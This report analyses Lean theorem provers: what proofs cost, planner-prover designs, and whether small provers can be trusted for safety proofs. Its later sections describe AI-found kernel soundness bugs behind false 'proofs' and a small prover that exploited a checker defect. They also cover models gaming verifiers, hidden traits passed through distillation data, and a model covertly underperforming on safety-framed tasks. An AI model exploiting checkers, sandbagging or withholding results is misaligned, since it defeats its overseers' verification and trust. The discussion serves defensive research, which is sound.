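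In a closer test, Chung and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both of Hilbert's roles. This version scored 83.6% on miniF2F, less than Hilbert had scored with gpt-oss-120b and the Goedel prover. Replacing the proving step with their own tool-using prover raised the score only to 84.4%, although the same model with tools and 32 attempts reached 97.1% outside Hilbert. The loss of the specialist may have contributed to the lower scores, but something other than the quality of the prover was probably limiting the system.

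The best evidence for keeping a specialized prover is still a March 2026 result in which Goedel-Code-Prover-8B proved more VERINA tasks than Gemini 3 Flash did with the same planner.

Newer systems often keep the division of labour but drop the small model. *OpenProver* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), for instance, describes a planner, workers and verifiers that all run on a general reasoning model. A small prover may still save money on easy lemmas, but none of these studies compares a small prover paired with a current frontier planner against the frontier model alone at equal cost.

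### What the split means for trust

A bad plan can't make a false theorem pass, because Lean checks both the proofs of the lemmas and the step from the lemmas to the theorem. A false lemma wastes time because no prover can prove it, but an irrelevant one does no harm.

This protection depends on checking the assembled proof against the original theorem. Goedel-Architect rejects any blueprint that changes the theorem's statement or adds an axiom. The agent in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* temporarily treats its lemmas as axioms, so a proof is complete only when every lemma it uses has a proof. Baba and colleagues found that a popular tool for checking proofs quickly had a bug that could let invalid ones through, and rechecked their results with a full Lean build.

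The final check is necessary even when the prover is specialized. Jiang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's output sometimes included doubts about the problem statement after a failed attempt, and sometimes showed what they call "conscious cheating behaviors".

The split does much less to remove the need for a powerful model. Lean can reject a bad proof, but it can't supply a missing plan, and a failed search doesn't show whether the theorem was false, the planner wasn't good enough, or the planner withheld a plan it could have written. A person could write the plan instead, and Goedel-Architect can already start from a published human solution. Human plans might suit proofs about software whose programmers know why it works, but none of these experiments tests how much a small prover could prove from one.

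## What a proof costs

Small models usually cost less per token than frontier models, but users also pay for failed proof attempts. Cost per solved problem accounts for this by dividing the total spent on all attempts at a set of problems by the number of problems solved.

If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a proof takes 1/p attempts and costs c/p dollars on average. Suppose a small prover costs 1 cent per attempt and a frontier model costs $2. On an easy lemma, they might succeed 20% and 95% of the time, so a proof costs 5 cents with the small prover and $2.11 with the frontier model. On a hard theorem, the success rates might be 0.1% and 50%, so a proof costs $10 with the small prover and $4 with the frontier model. At these prices, the small prover is cheaper only if its success rate is more than 1/200 of the frontier model's.

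Asher and colleagues measured the cost per solved problem for seven general models on 52 lemmas from finished Lean projects. Each model had one attempt per lemma in the same agent loop. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 47 lemmas at 4.1 cents each, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49 at 52.6 cents each, and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo solved all 52 at 8 cents each. A frontier model is therefore poor value for routine lemmas, although the cheaper models in this comparison were also general models rather than small specialized provers.

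### Leanstral 1.5

Leanstral 1.5, Mistral AI's sparse Lean model from July 2026, falls between the small provers and the frontier models. Unlike most small provers, it learned to edit files, read Lean's error messages and keep working through long sessions. Mistral AI gave it eight attempts at each PutnamBench problem and varied the token limit per attempt.

| Token limit per attempt | Solved, of 672 |
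|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

At the lowest limit shown here, Leanstral did no better than Pythagoras-32B, which solved 48 problems with 32 attempts per problem, each about 19,000 tokens long. Leanstral gained much more from additional tokens. It solved 587 problems with at most 32 million tokens per problem, while Pythagoras-32B solved 93 with 2,048 attempts, or about 38 million tokens, per problem.

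Mistral AI, the seller, puts the cost at about $4 per problem, but its announcement doesn't explain how the company calculated this figure.

Mistral AI also created FLTEval, a benchmark based on real changes to a large Lean project that is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. For each change, a model must complete all the proofs and correctly define any new concepts. Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9 with one attempt and 43.2 with eight. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 and cost seven times as much as Leanstral's eight attempts.

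Mistral AI had published more detailed costs for the first version of Leanstral.

| Model | Attempts | Cost of the benchmark | FLTEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral (first version) | 1 | $18 | 21.9 |
| Leanstral (first version) | 2 | $36 | 26.3 |
| Leanstral (first version) | 8 | $145 | 31.0 |
| Leanstral (first version) | 16 | $290 | 31.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | $184 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | $549 | 23.7 |
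| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | $1,650 | 39.6 |

Going from 8 attempts to 16 cost another $145 and added only 0.9 points, so the first version of Leanstral probably would not have matched Opus with more attempts. Leanstral 1.5 scored higher than Opus because the model itself improved.

These comparisons probably favour Leanstral. Mistral AI ran the Claude models in its own coding tool, and a change of tool can reverse the ranking of two models, as happened with Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 on PutnamBench. Eight attempts are also less useful when a task includes a new definition, because Lean can't check which attempt defined it correctly. In addition, Opus 4.6 is several versions old.

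### Newer prices on PutnamBench

In July, $4 per problem looked very cheap compared with earlier reports. Logical Intelligence, which sells Aleph, had reported an average of about $68 for each of the 668 problems Aleph had solved by January. Requena and colleagues had reported $12.60 per problem for AxProverBase across five sets of problems, including those it failed to solve. If that is an average over all 1,122 problems, the cost per solved problem was about $21.

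Some newer systems built on general models cost no more than Leanstral. The table converts published costs into cost per solved problem. This assumes that Leanstral's $4 is an average over all 672 problems.

| Date | System | Solved | Cost per solved problem | Who reported the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2026 | Goedel-Architect (DeepSeek V4 Flash, unguided) | 508 | $0.58 | Its developers |
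| Jul 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 587 | About $4.60 | Mistral AI, the seller |
| Aug 2026 | Aleph | 672 | $74 | Logical Intelligence, the seller |
| By Sep 2026 | HOA (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 672 | $44.50 | Its developers |
| By Sep 2026 | Forall (Claude Opus 5) | 672 | $4.72 | Its developer |
| Oct 2026 | h1 (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 598 | $1.21 (estimate) | Moalla and colleagues |
| Oct 2026 | h1 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 642 | $6.62 | Moalla and colleagues |
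| Oct 2026 | h1 (GPT-5.5) | 670 | $9.20 | Moalla and colleagues |

Forall solved every problem, at about the same cost per solved problem as Leanstral. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open general model, solved slightly more problems than Leanstral at about a quarter of the cost. Leanstral's specialized training therefore no longer gives it a clear price advantage on this benchmark, though Leanstral was still the cheapest model in h1 for the easier problems.

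The averages depend heavily on how many of the hardest problems a developer tries to solve. The last 31 problems in Aleph's January total took an average of 26 hours and $349 each, and together they accounted for nearly a quarter of all the money spent. Those figures leave out earlier attempts at 12 problems whose statements Aleph had corrected. Moalla and colleagues spent about $6,200 running GPT-5.5 on the whole benchmark, which left two problems unsolved. Eight more attempts at each of these, one with a newly corrected statement, cost about $7,900. Leanstral's average would be higher if it included the cost of solving the 85 problems Leanstral missed.

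Harder theorems cost more to prove. Li and colleagues report that, of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, MerLean-Prover solved ten at an average of $118 and two hours each. GPT-5.6 Sol later solved 14 of the same 23 in h1 at $26 each. Neither cost includes the theorems left unsolved.

A model with a higher price per token can cost less per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but in h1 it solved 90 of the graduate algebra problems in FATE-X at $38 per problem, while Gemini solved 81 at $113. More reasoning can also save money. On 100 PutnamBench problems, Gemini solved 89 at $20.63 each with low reasoning effort. With high effort, it solved 99 at $5.34 each because it needed far fewer rounds with Lean.

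### What thousands of attempts cost

*Goedel-Prover-V2* and *Pythagoras-Prover* don't give dollar costs for their PutnamBench results, but the average length of an attempt in *Pythagoras-Prover* allows a rough estimate. The table below assumes that Pythagoras-32B costs $0.28 per million output tokens, the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash. This price is probably too low, since Pythagoras uses all 32 billion of its parameters for each token and DeepSeek V4 Flash uses only 13 billion.

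| Attempts per problem | Solved, of 672 | Estimated total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48 | $113 | $2.40 |
| 64 | 59 | $226 | $3.80 |
| 1,024 | 88 | $3,600 | $41 |
| 2,048 | 93 | $7,200 | $78 |

(The totals are slightly too high for a system that stops at its first success.)

At the same token price, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 598 problems in h1 for about $730. Pythagoras is affordable on the few problems it can solve quickly, but its last five solutions cost about $720 each. Much of the difference comes from h1's feedback and search tools, which Pythagoras did not have, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. It does show that using a small prover to write whole proofs is expensive on hard problems.

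The estimate also omits the cost of running Lean. With 2,048 attempts at each of 672 problems, Lean has to check about 1.4 million proofs. Cost studies often omit this checking, but Pythagoras's developers found it too expensive to check all the proofs used in the last stage of training.

### Tokens, computation and price

Token counts avoid some of the problems with prices. AxProverBase used an average of 1.4 million tokens per PutnamBench problem and at most 4.2 million, while Hilbert, which scored about the same in a single run, could use up to 1,880 million. Hilbert pairs Gemini 2.5 Pro with a 32-billion-parameter prover, so including a small prover didn't keep its token use low. But AxProverBase had a newer general model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may account for much of the difference.

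However, input tokens cost less than output tokens, and more than 70% of AxProverBase's tokens were input. Input cached from an earlier call costs even less, as little as a hundredth of the output price. The h1 loop benefits from caching because it continues the same session for many turns, whereas AxProverBase starts each round with a new prompt. In one comparison by Moalla and colleagues, h1 cost $9.00 per problem and AxProverBase cost $17.39.

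The Pythagoras developers calculate attention work only from the numbers of tokens read and written. Their measure therefore gives the same result for a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model that write equally long proofs, although the larger model does about eight times as much arithmetic per token. The developers designed the measure to compare fresh attempts with repairs that carry a long history, and they warn against reading it as a measure of small models' efficiency.

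That comparison also depends on how compute is measured. Pythagoras-32B's 1,024 fresh attempts and Goedel-Prover-V2's 184 self-correcting ones require nearly the same amount of attention computation. But Pythagoras reads and writes about 19.5 million tokens per problem, and Goedel about 14.8 million. Both models have 32 billion parameters, so a measure based on parameters and tokens would put Pythagoras's compute about a third higher.

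Prices are an even less reliable guide to computation. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an agent that ran Claude Opus 4.7 on PutnamBench problems for less than $5 each on a flat-rate subscription. At the list price per token, the same work would have cost about $29 per problem. Seed-Prover 1.5 has a public limit of 10 days per problem on an Nvidia H20 chip, but estimates of what that costs differ. Mistral AI estimates $300 or more and *Beyond the Library* about $168, which imply hourly rates of at least $1.25 and about $0.70 for the same chip.

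A model with a low price per token may still not run on modest hardware. Leanstral uses only about 6 billion parameters for each token, but all 119 billion have to be in memory. The sample setup in Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, the model's documentation page, splits it across four GPUs. This matters to anyone who wants to run a prover privately so that they can inspect and control it. AlphaProof is a more extreme case. Its network is small, but its largest compute budget would cost $12,000 per problem even at $1 per TPU-hour.

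### Trying the cheap model first

A user can lower the cost of proving a set of theorems by trying a cheaper model first. Serbanuta and colleagues proved the 1,325 VeriContest theorems about Rust programs at a median of about a dollar and three minutes each. When they tried the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first and used Claude Opus 5.5 only for what was left, the total cost fell to a third. Luna proved 86% of the theorems. The rest were probably the most expensive to prove, which would explain why the total didn't fall further. A small specialized prover could take Luna's place if it proved enough of the theorems.

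Knowing when to give up saves money too. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* describes an agent that uses Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and decides after each failure whether to try again. From the earlier failures, it estimates the next attempt's chance of success, q, and its cost, c. It continues only if

q − λc > 0

where λ is a number the user chooses, and a higher value makes the agent give up sooner. On 85 PutnamBench problems, this cut the cost by 28.9% on average without lowering the solve rate, compared with a fixed number of attempts. That is a useful saving, but it is small next to the differences between systems in the PutnamBench table.

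### Training and human effort

The cost of training a specialized prover is spread over the theorems it proves. A $100,000 training run adds $100 per proof over a thousand theorems, but only 10 cents over a million. Mistral AI doesn't give a training cost for Leanstral. NanoProof's reinforcement learning took 360 GPU-hours, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars, but NanoProof is much weaker than the leading small provers.

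Requena and colleagues point out that new versions of Lean and Mathlib come out so often that specialized provers can soon become less useful, and developers may have to pay to train them again. AxProverBase needs no training of its own. Its users help pay for Claude's training through the price of each token, but they share that cost with all of Claude's other customers.

On large projects, people's time may cost more than the models. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert, directing a team of AI agents, took about six weeks to move a verified C compiler from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean. The expert intervened 1,071 times. Nearly 89% of these interventions were about workflow and coordination, and only three gave technical direction. Better agents might therefore remove much of the expert's work, while a cheaper prover that needed more supervision could add to it. The paper's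 conclusion doesn't give the cost of the expert's time, but six weeks probably costs more than the $3,169 that Forall spent on all of PutnamBench.

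## Whether weaker, more trusted provers suffice for safety proofs

The case for giving safety proofs to a weak prover has four premises:

1. A proof checker rejects false proofs, so an accepted theorem is true whatever the prover's motives.
2. A small specialized prover deserves more trust than a frontier model.
3. Small provers can find the proofs that safety guarantees require.
4. Someone else can supply the formal statements and the plans for hard proofs.

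In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people could let a powerful AI they don't trust write programs and prove them safe, because people would have to trust only the specification and the checker. On this view, a strong prover is welcome. Dalrymple and colleagues also rely on the checker, but suggest using a system of limited capability for much of the work.

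If proof checkers never failed, they would stop a frontier model's false proofs as reliably as a small prover's. A weak prover would still have some appeal, since a frontier model might attack the computer it runs on or withhold a proof it could have found. Checkers do sometimes fail, which is another reason to use a weak prover.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is still open. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the kernel bug. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, as saying that the developers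 had a fix ready within an hour.

The kernel and nanoda had failed for unrelated reasons. Each lacked a check that the other performed, and the false proof exploited both gaps. The gap in nanoda was already public and nanoda's developer had fixed it, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

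This case shows the limits of using two checkers. If each let through one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors were unrelated, one faulty proof in a million would pass both. But that calculation applies only if the faults in proofs are accidental. A prover that searches for weaknesses can get past both checkers by finding one bug in each and writing a proof that exploits both bugs.

Other bugs turned up that summer:

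- A week before Gopinathan's report, Patrick Hulin had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a different kernel bug. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), it didn't affect people who checked proofs with comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs. The Collatz bug did, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges.
- On 21 August, Lean's developers fixed several more kernel bugs, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists. An OpenAI agent had built two distinct false proofs from one of them, and nanoda caught both. Another bug let through a false proof that nanoda also accepted.
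- In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as checked. The defect was outside the kernel, and the security firm had come across it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

De Moura expects more exploits of this kind. Openwall (2026), a site that carries security notices, quotes his comment on the Collatz proof: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

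A third checker would help, but it might share a bug with one of the others. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker written in Lean and an effort to prove parts of it correct. That effort had already exposed one soundness bug. Lean4Lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean would have rejected the August proof that both the kernel and nanoda wrongly accepted.

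These bugs weaken the first premise without refuting it. A prover could reach the Collatz bug only by writing a program that sends material straight to the kernel, since Lean's ordinary front end catches the error. A user who accepts only proofs written with a fixed list of standard tactics would therefore have been safe from it. Anyone can also recheck old proofs after each fix, although a system may already have acted on a guarantee by the time someone discovers the bug.

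### A small prover that exploited a defect

Small models can find defects too. In the first version of their DeepSeek-Prover-V2 paper, Ren and colleagues reported a surprising result: the 7-billion-parameter model, writing proofs without first reasoning in words, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter model had missed. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved 23 this way and only 11 with reasoning. The researchers noticed that it often used an unusual technique for counting finite sets, and presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning.

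At least some of these successes were false. Rute (2025) reported in a Lean forum post, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, that at least three of DeepSeek's proofs exploited a defect in the version of Lean used for testing. Two were PutnamBench proofs by the 7B model. Lean's front end failed to report an unfinished step and then never sent the theorem to the kernel. The unusual counting technique was one way to trigger the defect. It is unclear how many of the 13 extra solutions depended on it. Later papers credit the 671B model with 47 PutnamBench problems instead of the original 49, which may reflect rechecking or changes to the benchmark.

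Nothing suggests that the 7B model meant to deceive anyone. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the checker accepts, so a model that happens to find a loophole learns to use it. Similarly, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that on puzzles that require inferring a logical rule, models trained with an imperfect automatic check learned to pass it without inferring the rule. Choosing a small prover for its harmless motives would not protect a user against this.

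Stricter checking protects against this kind of loophole. Rute pointed out that Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms would have exposed the false proofs, because it would have reported that the theorems didn't exist. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu later ran all 438 of DeepSeek's released miniF2F proofs through the kernel, allowing only Lean's standard axioms, and all passed. Another participant in Rute's discussion recommended using the safest available checker during training too, so that models are never rewarded for exploiting a loophole.

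### Guards against cheating

Lean's *Comparator* explains that the tool compares every definition the theorem's statement depends on, because a hostile file could keep the theorem's wording and change what a word in it means. It can also run nanoda alongside the official kernel, so that a false proof would have to pass both. The Lean Language Reference notes that some of the recent bugs could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker. Comparator also requires that the user has not already compiled the untrusted file, because compiling it could have altered the trusted copy of the theorem.

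SafeVerify, an older tool from a member of the Lean community, does a similar job by comparing a compiled submission with a compiled reference file. Agents can also include safeguards in their own loops. EasyProver freezes the statements so that the model can change only the proof, and Ganguly and colleagues count a result only if comparator accepts it. Requena and colleagues describe AxProverBase's reviewing model as an extra layer on top of fixed checks, which is sensible because the model can also make mistakes.

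Comparator can't judge an answer that the prover has to fill in. Suppose a file leaves a blank for "true" or "false" and asks for a proof that the blank is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A prover could write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove the equivalence in one step. Lean's developers therefore ask users to check such answers separately.

All these guards work equally well on small provers and frontier models, so the argument for using a small prover must depend on the risk that remains after the user applies them.

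### Narrow training and open weights

A model trained on little besides mathematics would have little information about the people it might deceive. Few provers are trained this way. NanoProof, which didn't start from a general language model, comes closest, but it is much weaker than the leading small provers. Most of the stronger ones started as general language models such as Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on a much wider range of text before their Lean training.

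Training on proofs also doesn't necessarily remove the base model's other abilities. Goedel-Prover-V2 almost stopped calling software functions after it was trained on Lean, but a hundred examples restored most of that ability. A prover that writes only Lean may therefore still be able to do much more.

With open weights, a user can keep one version of the model, run it on a computer with no network connection, and test it as often as necessary, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time. Larger open models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 offer the same benefits, though they need far more hardware. Even with open weights, nobody can yet read billions of parameters and certify that they contain no hidden behaviour.

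Releasing a prover's weights also doesn't guarantee that its proofs are available to check. In the same audit, Yang and colleagues found that the files released as Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs contained only the original statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Anyone who wanted to confirm the published score would have to run the model again.

The best reason to trust a small prover is probably that it is less capable. If it runs offline and sends its output only to a checker, it can do harm only by fooling the checker, escaping from its sandbox or failing to find a proof. Frontier models have already found kernel bugs that experienced people had missed, and an 8-billion-parameter model seems much less likely to do so. Some risk remains, as the DeepSeek case shows, because trial and error during training can uncover a simple defect without much skill.

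### Hidden traits in frontier-made data

Larger models wrote much of the training data for small provers, so a prover might inherit some hidden tendency from a frontier model. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that something like this can happen. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, removed everything except the numbers, and trained a student model on the result. The student often came to prefer the same animal. Checking the proofs in Lean wouldn't necessarily remove such a signal, because a theorem has many valid proofs and the teacher's choice among them could carry it.

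Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed mainly between models that shared a base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's trait is a small change d to them. On some unrelated input, this changes the teacher's output by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step to imitate that output, its parameters change by

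s = ηJᵀJd

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

d · s = η|Jd|²

which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's trait, or at worst leaves it where it was. If the student has a different base model, its J is different too, and the overlap could just as well be negative.

Small provers have usually learned from models built on a different base model. DeepSeek's 7B prover started from an older 7B base model, while its 671B teacher started from DeepSeek-V3. Goedel-Code-Prover-8B started from Qwen3-8B and learned from GPT-5.2 and Gemini. The main exceptions are provers that learn from their own outputs, as Pythagoras does in its last training stage.

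More recent work suggests that this kind of transfer is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in open models, mostly with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the model's own. Transfer was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. It also depended on context. In one experiment, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

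Nief and colleagues mostly studied preferences for animals, and their results don't rule out a carefully designed attack. They warn that someone might deliberately use the effect to hide signals in training data. For ordinary distillation, though, hidden traits seem a smaller concern than the mistakes larger models make when they write formal statements, and Lean can't filter out those mistakes.

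### The proofs that safety proposals call for

The third premise is about the provers' ability, but most published scores come from different kinds of proof than a safety guarantee would need. Such a guarantee might need proofs about ordinary software, a controller for a physical machine, a neural network, or a mathematical model of the world. The table compares these needs with the closest benchmarks discussed above.

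| Subject of the proof | Typical claim | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems code | A function never overflows and returns the right result | Verification conditions from C projects and Lean translations of Rust | A single guarantee for a complete system |
| Controllers | A machine stays within safe limits | Drone autopilot code and applied mathematics | The motion of the machine |
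| Neural networks | Small changes to an input can't change the decision | None | The whole task |
| World models | The chance of a given harm stays below a limit | Exercises with unfamiliar definitions | Realistic models and safety requirements |

The largest body of evidence is on systems code, and it is discouraging for small provers in Lean. Even much larger specialized provers proved very few of the verification conditions from C projects. The best result for a fairly small model on real Rust code relied on an automatic solver for part of the proof.

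A simple controller illustrates the second row. Suppose a quantity x changes at the rate −x + w, where w is an unpredictable disturbance between −1 and 1. The quantity x starts between −1 and 1 and must stay between −2 and 2. When x = 1.5, the rate is at most −0.5, so x is falling. When x = −1.5, x is rising for the same reason. So x always stays between −1.5 and 1.5, which is within the limit.

For more complicated systems, engineers look for a function B that is at most 0 at the start, positive in every unsafe state, and decreasing whenever it equals 0. Here, B = x² − 2.25 works. Once someone has found B, the remaining proof may be a set of inequalities, which small provers handle well. Finding B is often the hard part, like finding an invariant when verifying a loop. A proof in Lean also needs a general theorem that connects the inequalities to the motion.

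Proofs about neural networks often consist mainly of calculation. If a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value is between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this for each layer gives limits on the network's output. But the limits can become too loose to be useful. For example, if two neurons both output a and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is 0, but this method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Dedicated programs use better versions of the method, and a proof checker could verify their results. A language model of any size may contribute little beyond proving that the method is sound.

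Evidence is most limited for proofs about world models. These models would introduce many definitions that no prover has seen, and small provers did worst on new definitions in Tao's exercises. Probability might also be a problem, judging by the AMBER results, though the general models in that test are now old.

### A thousand obligations

Even a very good average can be misleading, because a guarantee usually needs every one of its proofs. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 separate obligations, and a prover has a 99% chance of proving each one, independently of the others. The chance that it proves them all is

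0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 0.004%. On average it leaves ten obligations for someone else. To have an even chance of proving all 1,000, it would need a success rate of about 99.93% on each.

Real obligations aren't independent, because those that use the same difficult definition tend to fail together. Some projects would therefore have many failures and others none. This makes a complete success more likely than the calculation suggests, but the average number left unproved is still ten. More attempts may not help much, since the remaining obligations are the ones the prover keeps failing to prove.

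Whether ten leftover obligations matter depends on what they are. If they are routine lemmas, an expert could probably prove them, and the prover would have saved a lot of work. If one of them is the program's central invariant, the other 990 proofs may be of little use without it. Developers can also avoid some difficult proofs by rewriting code to make it easier to verify or dropping a feature they can't prove safe, as long as they still have time to change the design.

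Current small provers are far below 99% on realistic work. Microsoft's SymCrypt project needed about 5,100 theorems. If Goedel-Code-Prover-8B proved 68.8% of them, its rate on VERINA, about 1,600 would remain unproved. The actual number would probably be higher, since code in SymCrypt is harder than textbook programs. Frontier systems also leave statements unproved. EasyProver proved only about half of the AEGIS statements it tried, although some of the others may be false.

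A small prover can still do useful work alongside a stronger one, as the cheaper GPT-6 Luna did alongside Claude Opus 5.5 on the VeriContest theorems. Pairing them this way would let people rely less on a frontier model, but they would still need it for the hardest proofs.

### Who supplies the statements

People could write the statements themselves and leave only the proofs to a small prover. This is easiest when a statement is short, but Xena gives two examples of long ones. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which Axiom Math's system proved, depends on about 5,600 lines from an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional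 cases in the classification.

The author regards the existence of a proof as the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. That is reasonable for a famous theorem, because most mistakes in such a precise statement would make it false and so unprovable. A proof is much weaker evidence that a safety specification is correct, because a forgotten requirement makes the theorem easier to prove.

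A strong prover can also help find mistakes in a specification. In the audit of CLEVER, frontier agents exposed 80 faulty reference specifications, whereas Sosso and colleagues cite an earlier study in which automatic testing flagged only 18 of the benchmark's tasks as defective. A prover that only writes whole proofs would fail on an impossible task without showing its users why.

People can use a frontier model as a critic without trusting it much. If it reports that a specification is false or contradictory, Lean can check its counterexample. If it flags a missing requirement, a person can judge whether the model is right. The danger is that the model might find a mistake and not report it.

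Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) makes a more basic objection. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems such as living cells and human societies, which are too complicated to model precisely enough for a strong guarantee. Even a good model would require accurate measurements of the starting conditions. And shipping a proof with a physical device isn't enough, as it can be with code, because someone has to inspect the device to confirm that it matches the model.

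Some of the uses that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, such as translating C programs into Rust, need very little physics. Dickson's objection seems strong against guarantees about society or biology but much weaker against guarantees about software.

It also applies equally to every prover, since a frontier model's proof would rely on the same faulty world model. It even helps the case for small provers in one respect. If provable safety is realistic mainly for software, provers would not have to handle proofs about world models, where there is the least evidence that small provers work.

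### Proofs that a model withholds

A checker can reject a bad proof, but it can't show whether a model that returned nothing could have found a good one. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) gives a reason to take this seriously. It reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, without disclosing that it was doing worse work.

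By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size (10% versus 16%) requires about 490 independent tasks in each group. A handful of planted theorems with known proofs would reveal only a much larger drop in performance.

Formal proving offers a way to make withholding harder. A user can remove the comments from a Lean file and replace descriptive names with neutral ones, for example by renaming `shutdownController` to `f`, without changing what the theorem means. A model would then have less reason to suspect that the theorem concerns safety. This may not work for a large project whose structure reveals its purpose, and the model also loses names that might have helped it find a proof.

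Using several provers also helps against withholding, because only one capable prover has to return the proof. A false proof, by contrast, may need only one weakness in each checker to be accepted. A small prover can protect against withholding on any lemma it can prove, but the risk remains for the hardest lemmas, which only a frontier model can prove.
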